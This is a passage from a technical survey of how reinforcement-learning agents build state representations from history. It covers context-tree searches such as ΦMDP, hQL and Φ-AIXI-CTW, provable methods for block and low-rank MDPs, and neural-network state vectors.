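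However, testing splits one at a time misses patterns that appear only when several distinctions are combined, as in the game that depends on whether three coins show an odd number of heads. The agent may also make splits it doesn't need. If one useless distinction in 20 passes the test by chance, an agent with 1,489 candidate distinctions will find about 74 spurious ones at a single leaf. Yang-Zhao and colleagues suspect that both problems limited U-Tree's performance in their experiments.

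A person has to supply the symbols that U-Tree may split on and decide how strict the test should be.

### Hutter's split-and-merge search

In 2009 Hutter proposed judging the whole map by its code length instead of testing each split separately. His search picks a random state of the current context tree and, with equal probability, either splits it by one earlier observation or tries to merge it with its siblings. If the new tree gives a shorter code length, the search adopts it. If the code length is Δ bits longer, the search still adopts the tree with probability 2^−Δ, which lets it leave a map that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. It adopts a tree that adds one bit half the time, and one that adds ten bits about once in a thousand attempts.

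Occasionally accepting a worse map may not be enough to find the best one. In Hutter's coin-flip example, the reward depends on the last two flips, but a map that keeps one flip scores worse than a map that keeps none. After 32 flips the gap is 8.5 bits, so the search moves from no flips to one about once in 360 attempts. After 1,000 flips the gap is 21 bits, and the search makes that move about once in two million attempts. More data therefore increases the two-flip map's advantage but makes the search less likely to reach it.

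The complete ΦMDP agent combines the search with planning. It starts with a single state. While waiting for the next observation and reward, it runs the search and switches maps whenever it finds one with a lower cost than the current one. It then translates its whole history into states, estimates transition probabilities and rewards by counting, solves the resulting MDP and takes the best action. Hutter suggests a discount factor of 1 − 1/n in cycle n, so after 100 cycles the agent looks about 100 steps ahead.

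To make the agent explore, Hutter adds an imaginary state with a very high reward. The agent's counts include one pretend visit to this state from every state and action. After nine real attempts at an action, the agent estimates a 1/10 probability that the action leads to the imaginary state, and after 99 attempts, 1/100. The agent therefore favors actions it has rarely tried and actions that lead to parts of the MDP it has rarely visited. For a fixed MDP, if the imaginary state's reward is large enough, the agent makes only a polynomial number of suboptimal choices.

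But the bonus applies only to the states of the current map. In the lock that needs 30 correct moves, an agent whose map has a single state would just try left and right about equally often.

Hutter keeps the computation manageable by updating earlier results when the map changes. A split or merge affects only part of the cost, and the old map's values can serve as starting values for the new one. When a state splits, both new states can start with its old value. He presented the agent as a simple but complete starting point and ran no experiments with it. A designer must choose the family of trees, and the agent works only with small sets of actions and rewards.

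### Ten searches at once

Nguyen and colleagues built the first working version in 2011. Their agent takes 5,000 random actions, searches for a map that explains the resulting history, and then applies Q-learning to the states of the selected map.

Nguyen and colleagues search only among context trees whose state the agent can update from its previous state, its action and the new observation. For example, they exclude a tree with four states, for histories ending in 0, 11, 001 and 101. If the agent is in state 0 and then observes a 1, its next state is 001 or 101, depending on what came before the 0, which state 0 doesn't record. They call the trees that meet the condition Markov trees, though a state that can be updated this way doesn't necessarily predict well. After each split, the search makes any further splits needed to keep the tree Markov.

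The search method is parallel tempering. Ten searches run side by side at different temperatures, and hotter searches accept worse trees more readily. The hottest search has ten times the temperature of the coldest, so if the coldest accepts a particular change for the worse once in a thousand attempts, the hottest accepts it half the time. Searches at neighbouring temperatures occasionally swap trees. The swaps tend to move better trees to colder searches, which refine them, and worse trees to hotter searches, which change them more freely.

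Other rules make the procedure greedier. If a split lowers the cost, the search keeps it permanently and copies it to the other nine trees. In the experiments, each search ran for only 100 rounds, so the agent considered at most about 1,000 trees.

Once it has a map, the agent solves the estimated MDP by value iteration. To encourage exploration, it includes one imaginary maximum reward in each average. Q-learning then starts from these values and needs only one update per step, which takes little computation. The agent didn't search for another map later in these experiments, although the method allows it.

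Nguyen and colleagues tested the agent on four of the problems that Veness and colleagues had used for MC-AIXI-CTW. With learning switched off, they measured average reward over 5,000 actions, then averaged the results of ten runs. The table shows how the agents ranked.

| Problem | States in the map | ΦMDP against MC-AIXI-CTW | U-Tree | Active-LZ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 grid | 34 | Both optimal after 5,000 steps | Also optimal | Not optimal after 50,000 steps |
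| Tiger | 39 | Equal from 10,000 steps | Positive reward only after 50,000 steps | Far worse |
| Cheese maze | 43 | Slightly behind at first, equal from 10,000 steps | Worse | Worse |
| Kuhn poker | 89 | Comparable | Loses money | Loses money |

ΦMDP finished in minutes, while MC-AIXI-CTW took hours because it updates its model and plans ahead in every cycle. MC-AIXI-CTW also uses more memory as it runs, though Nguyen and colleagues didn't report how much memory either agent used.

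In the cheese maze, the mouse sees only which of the four sides of its cell have walls, so several cells look the same. The map found by the search is a tree that first branches on the latest observation. For the two ambiguous observations that matter most, it branches again on the last action and then on the observation before that action, so the mouse can tell which of the similar cells it has reached.

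Nguyen and colleagues credit the advantage over U-Tree to the global score. The experiment doesn't isolate the score's effect, since the agents also differ in how they gather data and learn values.

The same settings worked for all four problems without fine-tuning, which is encouraging. But a person chose the family of trees and the weights in the cost, and the problems all have few observations and need only a short memory.

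### When the benchmark policy is not optimal

Nguyen and colleagues say that the best agents in the tiger problem listened twice, opened a door if the hints agreed, and otherwise listened once more and followed the majority. They call this policy optimal. In a later paper on Q-learning, Daswani and colleagues instead treat waiting until the last two hints agree as the optimal policy.

Neither can be optimal. After two conflicting hints, a third leaves the agent only 85% sure, and opening a door then loses 6.5 on average (0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100). The agent does better to wait until one side has two more hints than the other.

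| When to open a door | Chance of gold | Hints per door | Reward per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hints agree, or after a third | 93.9% | 2.26 | 0.33 |
| The last two hints agree | 95.2% | 2.44 | 0.67 |
| One side leads by two hints | 97.0% | 2.68 | 1.08 |

The last figure is close to the 1.12 that Veness and colleagues measured for MC-AIXI-CTW, so the description of that agent's policy is probably inaccurate. Daswani and colleagues' search ended with a seven-state tree that keeps the last two observations. No policy based on this tree can track a lead of two, because the tree doesn't distinguish left-right-right from right-right. This map is small partly because it discards information the agent could have used to earn more reward.

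### Loops for longer memories

An ordinary context tree can't solve the T-maze if the corridor is too long, because the cue lies beyond the tree's depth. In *Feature Reinforcement Learning using Looping Suffix Trees*, Daswani, Sunehag and Hutter (2013) extended the search to trees with loops, where a branch can lead back to an earlier node instead of down to a new one.

At the junction of the T-maze, the agent reads its history backwards. Each corridor observation loops back to the same node in the tree, so the agent reaches a leaf only when it finds the cue. A tree with a few nodes is therefore enough for a corridor of any length. Loops could also handle a randomly flickering light, if both of its settings lead back to the same node.

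The idea comes from Holmes's *Looping Suffix Tree-Based Inference of Partially Observable Hidden State*, which covers environments that look random but are deterministic given their hidden state. Holmes proves that a finite history-based representation always captures the hidden state of such an environment, and gives an algorithm that learns the corresponding looping tree from a sufficient sample of experience. Daswani and colleagues applied these trees more widely, using ΦMDP's search and score.

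Their agent matched the earlier version on problems that need a short memory. In the T-maze, it outperformed agents based on long short-term memory (LSTM), a neural network with an internal memory. Bakker had used a T-maze in *Reinforcement Learning with Long Short-Term Memory* to show that such networks could learn to connect events far apart in time.

This is the clearest case in which widening the family of maps made an impossible problem solvable. The task also favours loops, because the corridor between cue and junction contains nothing the agent needs. A person still has to decide to include loops in the family, and including them gives the search more trees to consider. The consistency theorem for Hutter's cost doesn't cover these maps.

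### Searching with Q-learning

Daswani and colleagues' Q-learning agent, hQL, scores a map by the squared error of its Q-values plus a penalty on the number of Q-values. After 200 random actions, it considers up to ten small changes to the map at the end of every 100-step epoch. To score each change, it has to run Q-learning through the entire history, often several times, which takes more computation than a count-based score.

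The search uses simulated annealing, which accepts many changes for the worse at first and fewer as its temperature falls. Performance sometimes dropped suddenly when the agent changed its map, because it hadn't yet learned the new states' Q-values well.

One version uses context trees. Another replaces the tree with a list of yes-or-no features, such as "the observation two steps ago was 3", and calculates each Q-value by adding the weights of the features that are true. The search adds or removes one feature at a time. In the tiger problem, the tree needed 21 Q-values and the list usually needed 15 to 18 weights. In the cheese maze, the tree needed 64 Q-values and the list needed 36 weights. The tree version of hQL learned fastest in the maze, and ΦMDP caught up only in the last few of 100 epochs.

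A weighted sum takes less memory than a tree because it doesn't store a separate entry for every combination of features, so it can't represent a rule that depends on the combination. For example, if a player wins when two coins match, no weights on the individual coins can predict the result, but a tree with four leaves can.

The list made it possible to attempt partially observable Pac-Man. Each observation in the game has 16 bits, so a single split in an ordinary observation tree could create 65,536 branches. An intermediate method, context tree maximising, calculates the best tree directly instead of searching for it. It could play the game only with several workarounds, including discarding its model after every learning loop to save memory, and it needed 100 million steps. Daswani and colleagues instead used features that refer to single bits of the last four observations. The table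 compares the resources used.

| Agent | Processor cores | Memory | Time | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC-AIXI-CTW, 96 bits of context | 8 | 32 GB | 60 hours | 100,000 |
| MC-AIXI-CTW, 48 bits of context | 8 | 14.5 GB | 49.5 hours | 350,000 |
| hQL with single-bit features | 1 | 0.4 GB | 17.5 hours | 350,000 |

hQL earned about as much reward as the 48-bit version of MC-AIXI-CTW, with a thirty-sixth of the memory. The comparison rests on a single run. The larger MC-AIXI-CTW ran out of memory, so its replacement had a context of only two observations and looked two moves ahead instead of four. In a 2014 review, Hutter and two co-authors wrote that hQL had outperformed MC-AIXI-CTW on this game, but the original paper claims only comparable reward.

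The game's designers had already built much of the representation by reducing the maze to 16 bits about walls, food and ghosts. The person running hQL also had to set the penalty β, which was 0.02 for the cheese maze, 1.5 for the tiger and 2 for Pac-Man. The right value seemed to depend on how random the environment was, which an agent in an unfamiliar environment doesn't know in advance.

### Atari games and factored states

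By 2014 the group had turned to Atari games, where they planned to choose features by imitating an expert, a tree-search planner that could try out moves in the game simulator before making them. The planner made few mistakes, so its games contained little information about what happens after a bad move. The researchers therefore forced it to choose inferior moves some of the time. They then trained a statistical model to predict the planner's estimated returns from features of the game, so that an agent could later play without the simulator.

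The model fitted its training data well, so the researchers tentatively concluded that existing features might be adequate and that the gap between planning and learning agents might have another cause. They warned that a good fit doesn't guarantee good play, and they reported no game scores. The method also needs a stock of features and a simulator that can be rewound, so it doesn't test whether an agent can build a map from its own history.

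Hutter's 2009 companion paper, *Feature Dynamic Bayesian Networks*, proposed another way to reach larger problems. In the methods described so far, a state is just a label, and the agent learns separately how each state leads to every other. In a dynamic Bayesian network, the state is a list of features, and each feature's next value depends on the current values of only a few features.

Twenty yes-or-no features make about a million states, so a full transition table would need about a trillion probabilities for each action. If each feature depends on only three others, 160 probabilities per action are enough.

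Before the agent can score each candidate map, it now has to discover which features depend on which. According to the 2014 review, finding the best network under this kind of score is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Additional restrictions on the network can make the calculation feasible in practice, but the review still describes repeating it inside a search over maps as a problem. The review lists no experimental success for this approach, in contrast to context trees, looping trees and hQL. A designer would have to supply the initial features and the restrictions.

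### Features written in logic

Yang-Zhao and colleagues' 2022 agent, Φ-AIXI-CTW, also uses lists of features, but selects them from a large set that people write in a formal logic. Each feature is a predicate, a yes-or-no question about the history. Predicates can test for facts that no fixed window of recent symbols contains, such as whether the number of steps so far is a multiple of seven. The agent discards most of the predicates and uses the rest in place of recent bits in context tree weighting.

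To decide which predicates to discard, the agent checks whether the probability of each possible reward exceeds a threshold, given each combination of predicate answers and action. Rare rewards can have a lower threshold, since the agent would otherwise discard a predicate that signals them. The agent arranges the yes-or-no results as a binary decision diagram, a tree with one level for each predicate and identical parts merged. If both answers to a predicate lead to the same part of the diagram, the predicate makes no difference and the agent removes it. For example, if the result is yes exactly when the first and third predicates hold, the agent removes the second.

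A diagram over all the predicates would be too large, and the result would depend on the predicates' order. The agent therefore draws many small random subsets of them, reduces a diagram for each subset, and keeps the predicates that most often remain after reduction.

Earlier agents in this line select a single map, whereas Φ-AIXI-CTW uses context tree weighting to average over as many as 2^(2^D) models in time proportional to D, where D is the number of predicates left. However, the trees test the predicates in a fixed order, so a useless predicate near the top can still split the data into unnecessarily small groups.

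On four small problems, the agent did at least as well as U-Tree and PARSS-DT, another method that splits states when their values differ. It did better on a simplified taxi game and a betting game in which certain numbered rounds tend to pay. For every game except the taxi game, the researchers generated 1,000 predicates, including ones that captured the pattern the agent needed. In rock-paper-scissors, one predicate tested whether the opponent had just won with rock, which is when the opponent repeats its move.

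### Controlling an epidemic

The main test was a simulated epidemic in a network of 1,133 people with 5,451 connections. Each person is susceptible, exposed, infectious or recovered, but the agent sees only test results, which are missing for some people and can be wrong. At each step it can do nothing, quarantine a share of the best-connected people, or vaccinate a fifth of the population, chosen by how central they are in the network. Positive tests and the agent's own actions reduce its reward, and ending the epidemic adds 2 per person.

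The researchers generated 1,489 predicates. Most concerned the agent's recent actions, and 135 concerned the infection rate or how fast it was changing in different parts of the network. The selection procedure kept between 23 and 34 of them, depending on the experiment.

When positive tests carried a large penalty and vaccines were weak, the agent learned to quarantine almost constantly and ended the epidemic quickly. With stronger vaccines, it mostly vaccinated and quarantined only at certain moments. When the penalty was smaller, it intervened less often, and with weak vaccines its policy had no obvious pattern, though it did better than chance. U-Tree and PARSS-DT, given the same predicates, didn't improve.

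The choice of predicates greatly affected the agent's performance. When the researchers used a standard random forest to select 30 of them, performance declined during training. The forest selected none of the predicates about how fast the infection rate was changing, which the decision diagrams had kept in every experiment.

However, the diagrams were far from perfect and also kept some apparently random sequences of actions. The experiments drew 500 subsets of eight predicates each, so each predicate appeared fewer than three times on average. Two predicates that are useful only in combination had about a 1% chance of appearing together in at least one subset.

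The agent also kept vaccinating people who already had the highest level of immunity. It could hardly have learned to stop, because the 1,489 predicates didn't contain enough information to identify those people, and no selection method can supply information that the predicates lack. Yang-Zhao and colleagues expect that better predicates would solve this. They had already assumed that experts would provide the general form of the disease model, though not its parameters, and that the agent would have at least an approximate contact network, inferred from sources such as census data or contact tracing apps.

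### Adding knowledge while the agent runs

*Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents* (Yang-Zhao, Ng and Hutter, 2023) describes an agent, DynamicHedgeAIXI, that lets people supply the missing predicates later. It starts with a few models, each a context-tree mixture over its own predicates. New models can be added at any time, and old ones can be dropped to save memory. The agent chooses actions using a weighted average of the models' Q-values.

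After each step, the agent multiplies every model's weight by the probability that the model assigned to the reward the agent received. A model added later has made no predictions yet, so the agent treats it as if it had predicted exactly as well as the whole mixture so far. If ten equally weighted models have been running from the start, an eleventh begins with one eleventh of the total weight, no matter when it is added.

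Starting a new model at one eleventh of the total weight lets it outweigh the others sooner than if it inherited the weight of the model it replaced, which may be a millionth of the total. If it gives each reward 10% more probability than the other models do, it needs about 24 steps to outweigh them when it starts from one eleventh, and about 145 when it starts from a millionth.

Yang-Zhao and colleagues prove that the total squared error in the agent's estimated values, measured against the best sequence of models it could have switched between, grows with the number of switches times the logarithm of the number of models. Adding models therefore increases the error only slowly. Every active model predicts every reward, so the agent can evaluate all of them, like a forecaster who sees how every expert would have done. The theorem does not address whether the agent explores enough, and it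 compares the agent only with models that people have supplied.

The experiments simulated the human operator. The researchers sorted predicates into informative and uninformative ones. Every 4,000 steps, the agent dropped its lowest-weighted model and received a new one already trained on the previous 4,000 steps. In the first model, 5% of the predicates came from the informative set, and this share rose by five percentage points with each new model.

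In the taxi game and the epidemic, DynamicHedgeAIXI made little progress until it began to receive useful models, and then improved quickly. It learned faster than a version in which new models inherited old weights, and did far better than U-Tree and PARSS-DT. In rock-paper-scissors, which needs only two predicates, DynamicHedgeAIXI eventually played optimally but was less stable than U-Tree, probably because it kept shifting weight to new models.

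These results show that the agent can recognise a better model soon after receiving it. The simulated operator already knew which predicates were informative, so the experiments don't test whether a person could provide such models on schedule. Yang-Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their approach places a huge burden of learning on the human expert. They suggest running the 2022 selection procedure repeatedly on small batches of predicates, and eventually using programs that invent new predicates.

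## When can a representation be learned from raw observations with a guarantee?

None of the searches in the previous section has a bound on how much experience it needs to find a good map. Over the past decade, researchers have proved such bounds for algorithms that build a map from raw observations, but only by assuming much more about the environment. Papini and colleagues treat this work as separate from research on choosing among given representations.

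### Block MDPs

Suppose a robot moves among a few rooms and sees only what its camera shows. Lighting and viewing angle vary, so the robot almost never sees the same image twice, but every image is enough to identify the room. Du, Krishnamurthy and colleagues named this kind of environment a block MDP in *Provably efficient RL with Rich Observations via Latent State Decoding* (2019). It has a few hidden states (here, the rooms), which form an ordinary MDP. Each hidden state produces random observations from its own set, and these sets don't overlap.

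There is therefore a function, called a decoder, that returns the right room for every image. It is a map φ that depends only on the latest observation. With the decoder, a robot could count its visits to each room and learn as easily as in the corridor with visible numbers. But nobody tells the robot which room it is in, so it has no labelled images to learn the decoder from.

### Learning the rooms one step at a time

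Du and colleagues' algorithm, PCID, gets its labels from the robot's movements. The robot acts in episodes of H steps, each starting in the same place, say, the hall. Going left leads to the kitchen with probability 0.9 and to the office with probability 0.1, and going right reverses these probabilities.

The robot first goes left or right at random many times, recording each action and the image that follows. It then trains a model, such as a neural network, to predict the action from the image. The best possible prediction is a 90% chance that the robot went left for any kitchen image, and a 10% chance for any office image. Other details of the image don't change the prediction, because they depend only on the room.

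Next, the robot groups images with similar predictions. It finds two groups, which correspond to the two rooms, and assigns each new image to the closest group. This assignment rule is its decoder for the second step of an episode. With the decoder, the robot can count how often each action leads to each group and calculate which policy is most likely to reach each group.

For the third step, the robot uses these policies to visit each room, takes a random action there and trains a new predictor, this time to identify both the previous room and the action. The robot can label the previous room because it already has a decoder for that step. Each decoder lets the robot explore one step further and collect the data it needs to learn the next decoder.

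For each hidden state, the robot learns a policy that reaches it with nearly the highest possible probability. It ignores rewards while learning these policies, so it would not get stuck on the 30-move lock, where every reward is 0 until the lock opens. Once it can reach every state, it can sample the rewards in each one and work out the best policy.

### How much experience this takes

If moves never fail, PCID needs a number of episodes of order

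M² · K² · H · log|G|

apart from other logarithms, where M is the largest number of hidden states at any step, K is the number of actions, and |G| is the number of functions the predictor can choose from. The size of G depends mainly on how many candidate decoders there are. With four rooms, two actions, ten steps and 2^10,000 candidate functions, the formula gives about 4.4 million episodes.

The number of possible images doesn't appear in the bound. A black-and-white camera with 100 × 100 pixels can produce 2^10,000 different images, and one with a million pixels can produce far more, but the bound is the same for both if the class G is the same size.

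This works only because G is restricted. A class containing every possible decoder from n images to four rooms would have 4^n members, and the logarithm of 4^n is proportional to n, so the bound would again depend on the number of images. *FLAMBE* proves that some restriction is necessary. In its example, each of n images has its own correct action out of two, and an agent learns nothing about one image from another. For any algorithm that stops after at most n/2 episodes, there is some assignment of correct actions for which its policy is at least 1/8 short of the optimum with probability at least 1/8.

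Within a suitable class, the logarithm is a great improvement on the √J in the regret bound for choosing among J maps, although the two guarantees measure different things. Every function in G is tested on the same prediction task, so each image provides evidence for or against all of them at once.

Du and colleagues tested PCID on a simulated combination lock. At each step, two of the four actions keep the agent in a good state, and the other two send it to a dead end for the rest of the episode. The agent can receive a reward only at the last step. Q-learning with random exploration could not solve locks of 15 or more steps within 100,000 episodes, even with direct access to the hidden states. PCID received only observations padded with random bits, yet its advantage over Q-learning grew exponentially with the lock's length.

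### Rooms that the robot always reaches in the same proportions

PCID can't separate two rooms if the robot's previous room and action give no clue about which one it has reached. Suppose the same routes lead to the pantry and the cellar, always in the proportion 70 to 30. The backward predictions are then the same for both rooms, so PCID merges them. Du and colleagues exclude such cases by assumption.

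Misra, Henaff and colleagues (2019) drop this assumption in *Kinematic State Abstraction and Provably Efficient Rich-Observation Reinforcement Learning*. They point out that merging the pantry and the cellar doesn't harm exploration, because any policy that makes one more likely makes the other more likely in the same proportion. Their algorithm, HOMER, also learns a second grouping, based on what happens next, which can separate the two rooms.

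HOMER learns both groupings by training a predictor to distinguish real transitions from fake ones. Half of its examples contain an image, an action and the image that actually followed. In the other half, the second image comes from a different episode. The best estimate of the probability that a transition is real is

T / (T + ρ)

where T is the probability of moving to the second room from the first with that action, and ρ is how often the second room occurs in the data overall. For going left from the hall and arriving in the kitchen, this is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5), or 0.64. For going right it is 0.17. The predictor must first reduce each image to one of N labels and can use only the labels and the action, so it has to give the same label only to images that behave alike.

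HOMER's bound on the number of episodes has several terms, including

N⁸K⁴H / η³ and N⁶KH · ln|Φ| / η³

where |Φ| is the number of candidate decoders and η is the highest probability with which any policy can reach the least accessible hidden state. For N = 10, K = 4, H = 10 and η = 0.5, the first term alone is about two trillion. The algorithm does much better in practice. In one test, random search had a chance of 10^−100 of finding the best reward, and HOMER consistently found a nearly optimal policy.

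A learned decoder doesn't always have to recover every hidden state. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Block MDPs* (2022) reports that a later algorithm solved a combination lock even though its decoder could not reliably separate the two good states at steps 10 and 20. The agent didn't need to tell them apart at those steps.

### Low-rank MDPs

Block MDPs are a special case of low-rank MDPs, which *FLAMBE* studies. In a low-rank MDP, the probability that observation x′ follows observation x and action a has the form

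P(x′ | x, a) = f₁(x, a) · g₁(x′) + … + f_d(x, a) · g_d(x′)

with a small number d of terms. In the robot's case, fᵢ could be the probability of moving to room i, and gᵢ the probability that room i produces the image x′. The agent has to learn both sets of functions.

The rooms' images may now overlap, so a picture of a bare white wall could come from either the kitchen or the office. This makes the class much larger. *FLAMBE* gives examples with only two terms that would need as many hidden states as there are observations if they were written as block MDPs. But what follows the white wall can depend only on the picture and the next action, not on which room the robot is in. The latest observation is therefore still a Markov state, so remembering earlier images would not help.

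The FLAMBE algorithm uses maximum likelihood to fit the functions fᵢ and gᵢ to all the transitions it has seen. It then uses the fitted model to plan policies that lead to combinations of features it has rarely encountered, follows those policies to collect more data, and fits the model again. If these functions are probabilities, as in the robot example, the bound on the number of episodes grows with the 11th power of the episode length instead of the 22nd.

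### States made of predictions

An agent that does need memory can define its state by what it expects to observe. A predictive state representation is a list of probabilities for future observations, given particular future actions.

In the corridor with hidden square numbers, for example, an agent that is not at the goal needs only two predictions: the probability of seeing the goal after one move east and after one move west. From square 2 these are 0.9 and 0.1, from square 4 they are 0.1 and 0.9, and from square 1 both are 0. If the agent's belief vector is (0.1, 0.164, 0, 0.736), the predictions are 0.22 and 0.68. One can also calculate the belief vector from the predictions, so the two contain the same information. But the predictions refer only to things the agent can observe, and it can check them without knowing that there are four squares.

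Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2022) proved the first polynomial bound on how much experience an agent needs to find a near-optimal policy in such environments (*PAC Reinforcement Learning for Predictive State Representations*). The bound has no explicit polynomial dependence on the number of states or observations, but the agent must start with a class of models that contains the true one.

The theorem covers several kinds of POMDP, including those in which the last m observations and actions determine the hidden state. The T-maze is one of these only if m is at least the length of the corridor. The theorem bounds the amount of experience needed but does not bound the computing time.

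### A class that contains the answer, and a solver to search it

All these guarantees assume that the candidates include a correct decoder or model. *Representation Learning with Multi-Step Inverse Kinematics* (2023), which presents a later algorithm for block MDPs, still makes this assumption. Maillard and colleagues similarly assume that their list of candidates contains a Markov map, but here the set of candidates can be exponentially large.

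PCID, HOMER and FLAMBE leave the search of such a class to a subroutine, called an oracle, that takes a dataset and returns the best-fitting function. The algorithms run in polynomial time if the subroutine does. Trying every function takes time proportional to the size of the class, not to its logarithm, so a class of 2^10,000 functions is impossible to search this way even when learning needs only millions of episodes.

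Programmers usually train a neural network instead, which often works but comes with no guarantee. The theory has had limited influence on this practice. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) mentions block MDPs as relevant but doesn't cover them.

According to *To Distill or Decide?* (2025), learning in block MDPs is typically intractable because supervised learning, or learning to predict labels from examples, is itself intractable. Neural networks often predict labels well despite this, so one might hope that an agent with a good predictor could also explore efficiently.

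### Exploration can be harder than prediction

Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2024), in *Exploration is Harder than Prediction*, proved that this hope fails in some block MDPs if a certain cryptographic assumption holds. The assumption is about a noisy version of the game in which the winner depends on whether an odd number of secret coins land heads. Without noise, the secret coins are easy to identify. With noise, the answer is right only with probability ½ + δ, and the assumption is that the time needed to identify the coins grows faster than any polynomial in 1/δ.

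The simplest example lasts two steps. The hidden state is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the agent can keep it or flip it. To be sure of reaching state 0, the agent has to recognise the first state from its observation. The observation shows a set of coin flips and one extra bit. This bit is the hidden state, flipped if a secret subset of the coins has an odd number of heads, and then flipped again with probability ½ − δ. The observation also contains an encrypted copy of the hidden state, so a correct decoder exists, but using it requires knowing which coins are in the secret subset.

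A supervised learner receives a label with each observation. Suppose the label matches the hidden state with probability ½ + ε. Adding the label to the extra bit (with 1 + 1 = 0) cancels the hidden state and gives an answer about the secret coins that is right with probability ½ + 2δε.

The exploring agent has no labels, but it can also cancel the hidden state by adding the extra bits from an episode's two observations and accounting for its own action. Both bits are noisy, so the result is right only with probability ½ + 2δ². For δ = 0.001 and ε = 0.1, the supervised learner's answers are right 50.02% of the time and the agent's 50.0002%. Under the assumption, this lower accuracy makes the agent's problem much harder.

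The example is limited because an agent that acts at random already reaches both states half the time. The full proof uses longer episodes, in which random actions explore badly. It shows that for any constant C there are block MDPs in which exploration takes at least (H · K · S · log|Φ|)^C times as long as prediction, where S is the number of hidden states. The prediction problem here covers only data that those environments could produce.

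A second theorem shows that, under another cryptographic assumption, a reward-seeking agent needs exponential time in some block MDPs. This holds even if the agent can call a prediction subroutine at any time, unless the subroutine is exponentially accurate. In these environments, every fixed sequence of actions leads to the same mixture of hidden states, so the agent can't find anything useful to predict.

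The two theorems rule out an efficient method that works in every block MDP and relies only on this kind of prediction. They don't show that the robot's problem is hard, because ordinary camera images don't encrypt the room. Golowich and colleagues also list cases in which prediction is enough. One is an environment whose moves never fail, where the agent can explore using fixed sequences of actions. Another is learning from existing data that cover all the states.

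### Which prediction problem is enough

Rohatgi and Foster (2025), in *Necessary and Sufficient Oracles*, identified a prediction problem that is as hard as exploration. The learner receives labeled pairs of observations, where each label depends on both hidden states, and has to predict the labels of new pairs. HOMER's task of telling real transitions from fake ones is of this type. Rohatgi and Foster proved that an agent with a solver for such problems can explore any block MDP efficiently. They also proved that, under a mild condition on the decoder class, an efficient exploration method can be turned into a solver for the pair problem.

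An agent that can return to any earlier observation and try again, as in a simulator that saves its state, only needs to predict labels from single observations to learn a representation with a guarantee. *To Distill or Decide?* notes that an agent also gains a provable computational advantage if it can see the hidden states during training. A robot in a real building usually can't return to earlier observations or see the hidden states.

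Low-rank MDPs appear to be harder. Rohatgi and Foster showed, under a different cryptographic assumption, that solving the corresponding single-observation problem is not enough for these MDPs, even if the agent can return to earlier observations. They left open whether solving the pair problem would be enough without such returns. *Breaking the Computational Barrier* (2026) measures the difficulty of learning in low-rank MDPs by how many calls an algorithm makes to a supervised learner and how accurate those calls must be. It uses this measure to compare common subroutines, such as evaluating a policy and finding the best one. The comparison is based on the best known methods, so methods that need fewer or less accurate calls may exist.

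### What these guarantees give up

The robot in a block MDP starts again in the hall after every episode, so a mistake affects at most one episode. Hutter's general setting allows any computable environment and has a single continuous history with no resets, so an early mistake, such as falling down the stairs, could do permanent damage.

A decoder that reads only the latest observation also fails in the T-maze, where the junction looks the same whichever cue the agent saw. Predictive states retain information from earlier observations, but someone must still specify a class of models that contains the environment.

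Block MDPs also force the agent to represent things that don't affect its reward. If clouds drift past the window in a partly predictable way, they have to be part of the hidden state, because the robot's position alone doesn't account for how successive images are related. Twenty independent yes-or-no details of this kind would multiply the number of hidden states by about a million. Hutter designed his score to ignore such details. The guarantees for block MDPs also don't cover learning a map that preserves every Q-value but isn't Markov.

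The size of the class is less of an obstacle. The candidate decoders could be all programs of up to 1,000 bits, each with a time limit. PCID's bound depends on the natural logarithm of their number, which is about 694, so it would grow only in proportion to the length of the programs. By contrast, IBLB, the agent that works through an infinite list of maps, may need about 2^1,024 steps to reach a map described by 20 bits. Recognising a kitchen surely takes more than 1,000 bits, but PCID would need only about ten times as many episodes for programs ten times as long. The difficulty is finding the right program, since trying them one by one would mean testing about 2^1,000 programs even at 1,000 bits.

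## How do neural-network agents form their states?

Gradient descent can search an enormous class of functions without trying them one by one. A neural network computes its output from an input and a set of adjustable numbers called weights. Gradient descent repeatedly changes all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces a measure of error called the loss. Agents that learn from images usually form their states this way.

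### A vector instead of a label

A recurrent network carries a vector, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers, from one cycle to the next:

zₜ = f(zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ, rₜ)

The vector starts at a fixed value and the function f stays the same, so zₜ depends only on the history and is therefore a state representation, φ(hₜ). In the T-maze, such a network could set one number to 1 or −1 when the cue appears and leave it unchanged along a corridor of any length.

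A transformer computes its state vector from the symbols in a window of limited length. Its attention mechanism weights each earlier symbol by its relevance to the current one, so the network can pick out an old observation directly, whereas a context tree first has to branch on everything that came after it. Anything older than the window is lost. A simpler option, often used for Atari games, is to feed the last few images into a network without memory.

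Echchahed and Castro define state representation learning as learning a function φ that maps sequences of observations to vectors. Another network then turns the vector into Q-values or an action. Each setting of the weights gives a different φ, so a designer who picks an architecture also picks a set Φ of possible functions, without listing its members. Hutter's search tries one split or merge and then checks the score, whereas gradient descent calculates which way to move each of a million weights before it moves any of them.

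The same state vector hardly ever occurs twice, so the agent can't count visits to it. Instead, it relies on similar vectors having similar values. Echchahed and Castro want the value to change smoothly between neighbouring vectors, even if the observations behind them look different. The designer therefore has to decide which histories the network should place close together, rather than which it should merge into one state.

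### Four training signals

The most direct training signal is the squared error in the agent's own Q-values, as in the criterion of Daswani and colleagues but without the penalty for the number of Q-values. It fits Hutter's principle of keeping what matters for reward, and it does not train the network to track clouds. But the target for each Q-value depends on the estimated value of the next state, so it changes during learning. Predicting the immediate reward avoids this problem but, like a code for rewards alone, can miss information the agent needs when rewards are delayed.

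Another signal is self-prediction, in which the network predicts its next vector from the current vector and action. The loss is the squared distance between the predicted and actual vectors. Combined with reward prediction, this loss resembles Hutter's Cost, which adds the code length of the states to that of the rewards.

The two can still disagree, as in the betting game. Under Cost, remembering the coin always adds one bit per cycle, because the next coin is unpredictable. Unless the designer fixes the scale of the vectors, a network can store the coin as 0.01 or −0.01 instead of 1 or −1, and multiply by 100 when it predicts the reward. The unpredictable coin then adds only 0.0001 per cycle to the loss instead of 1.

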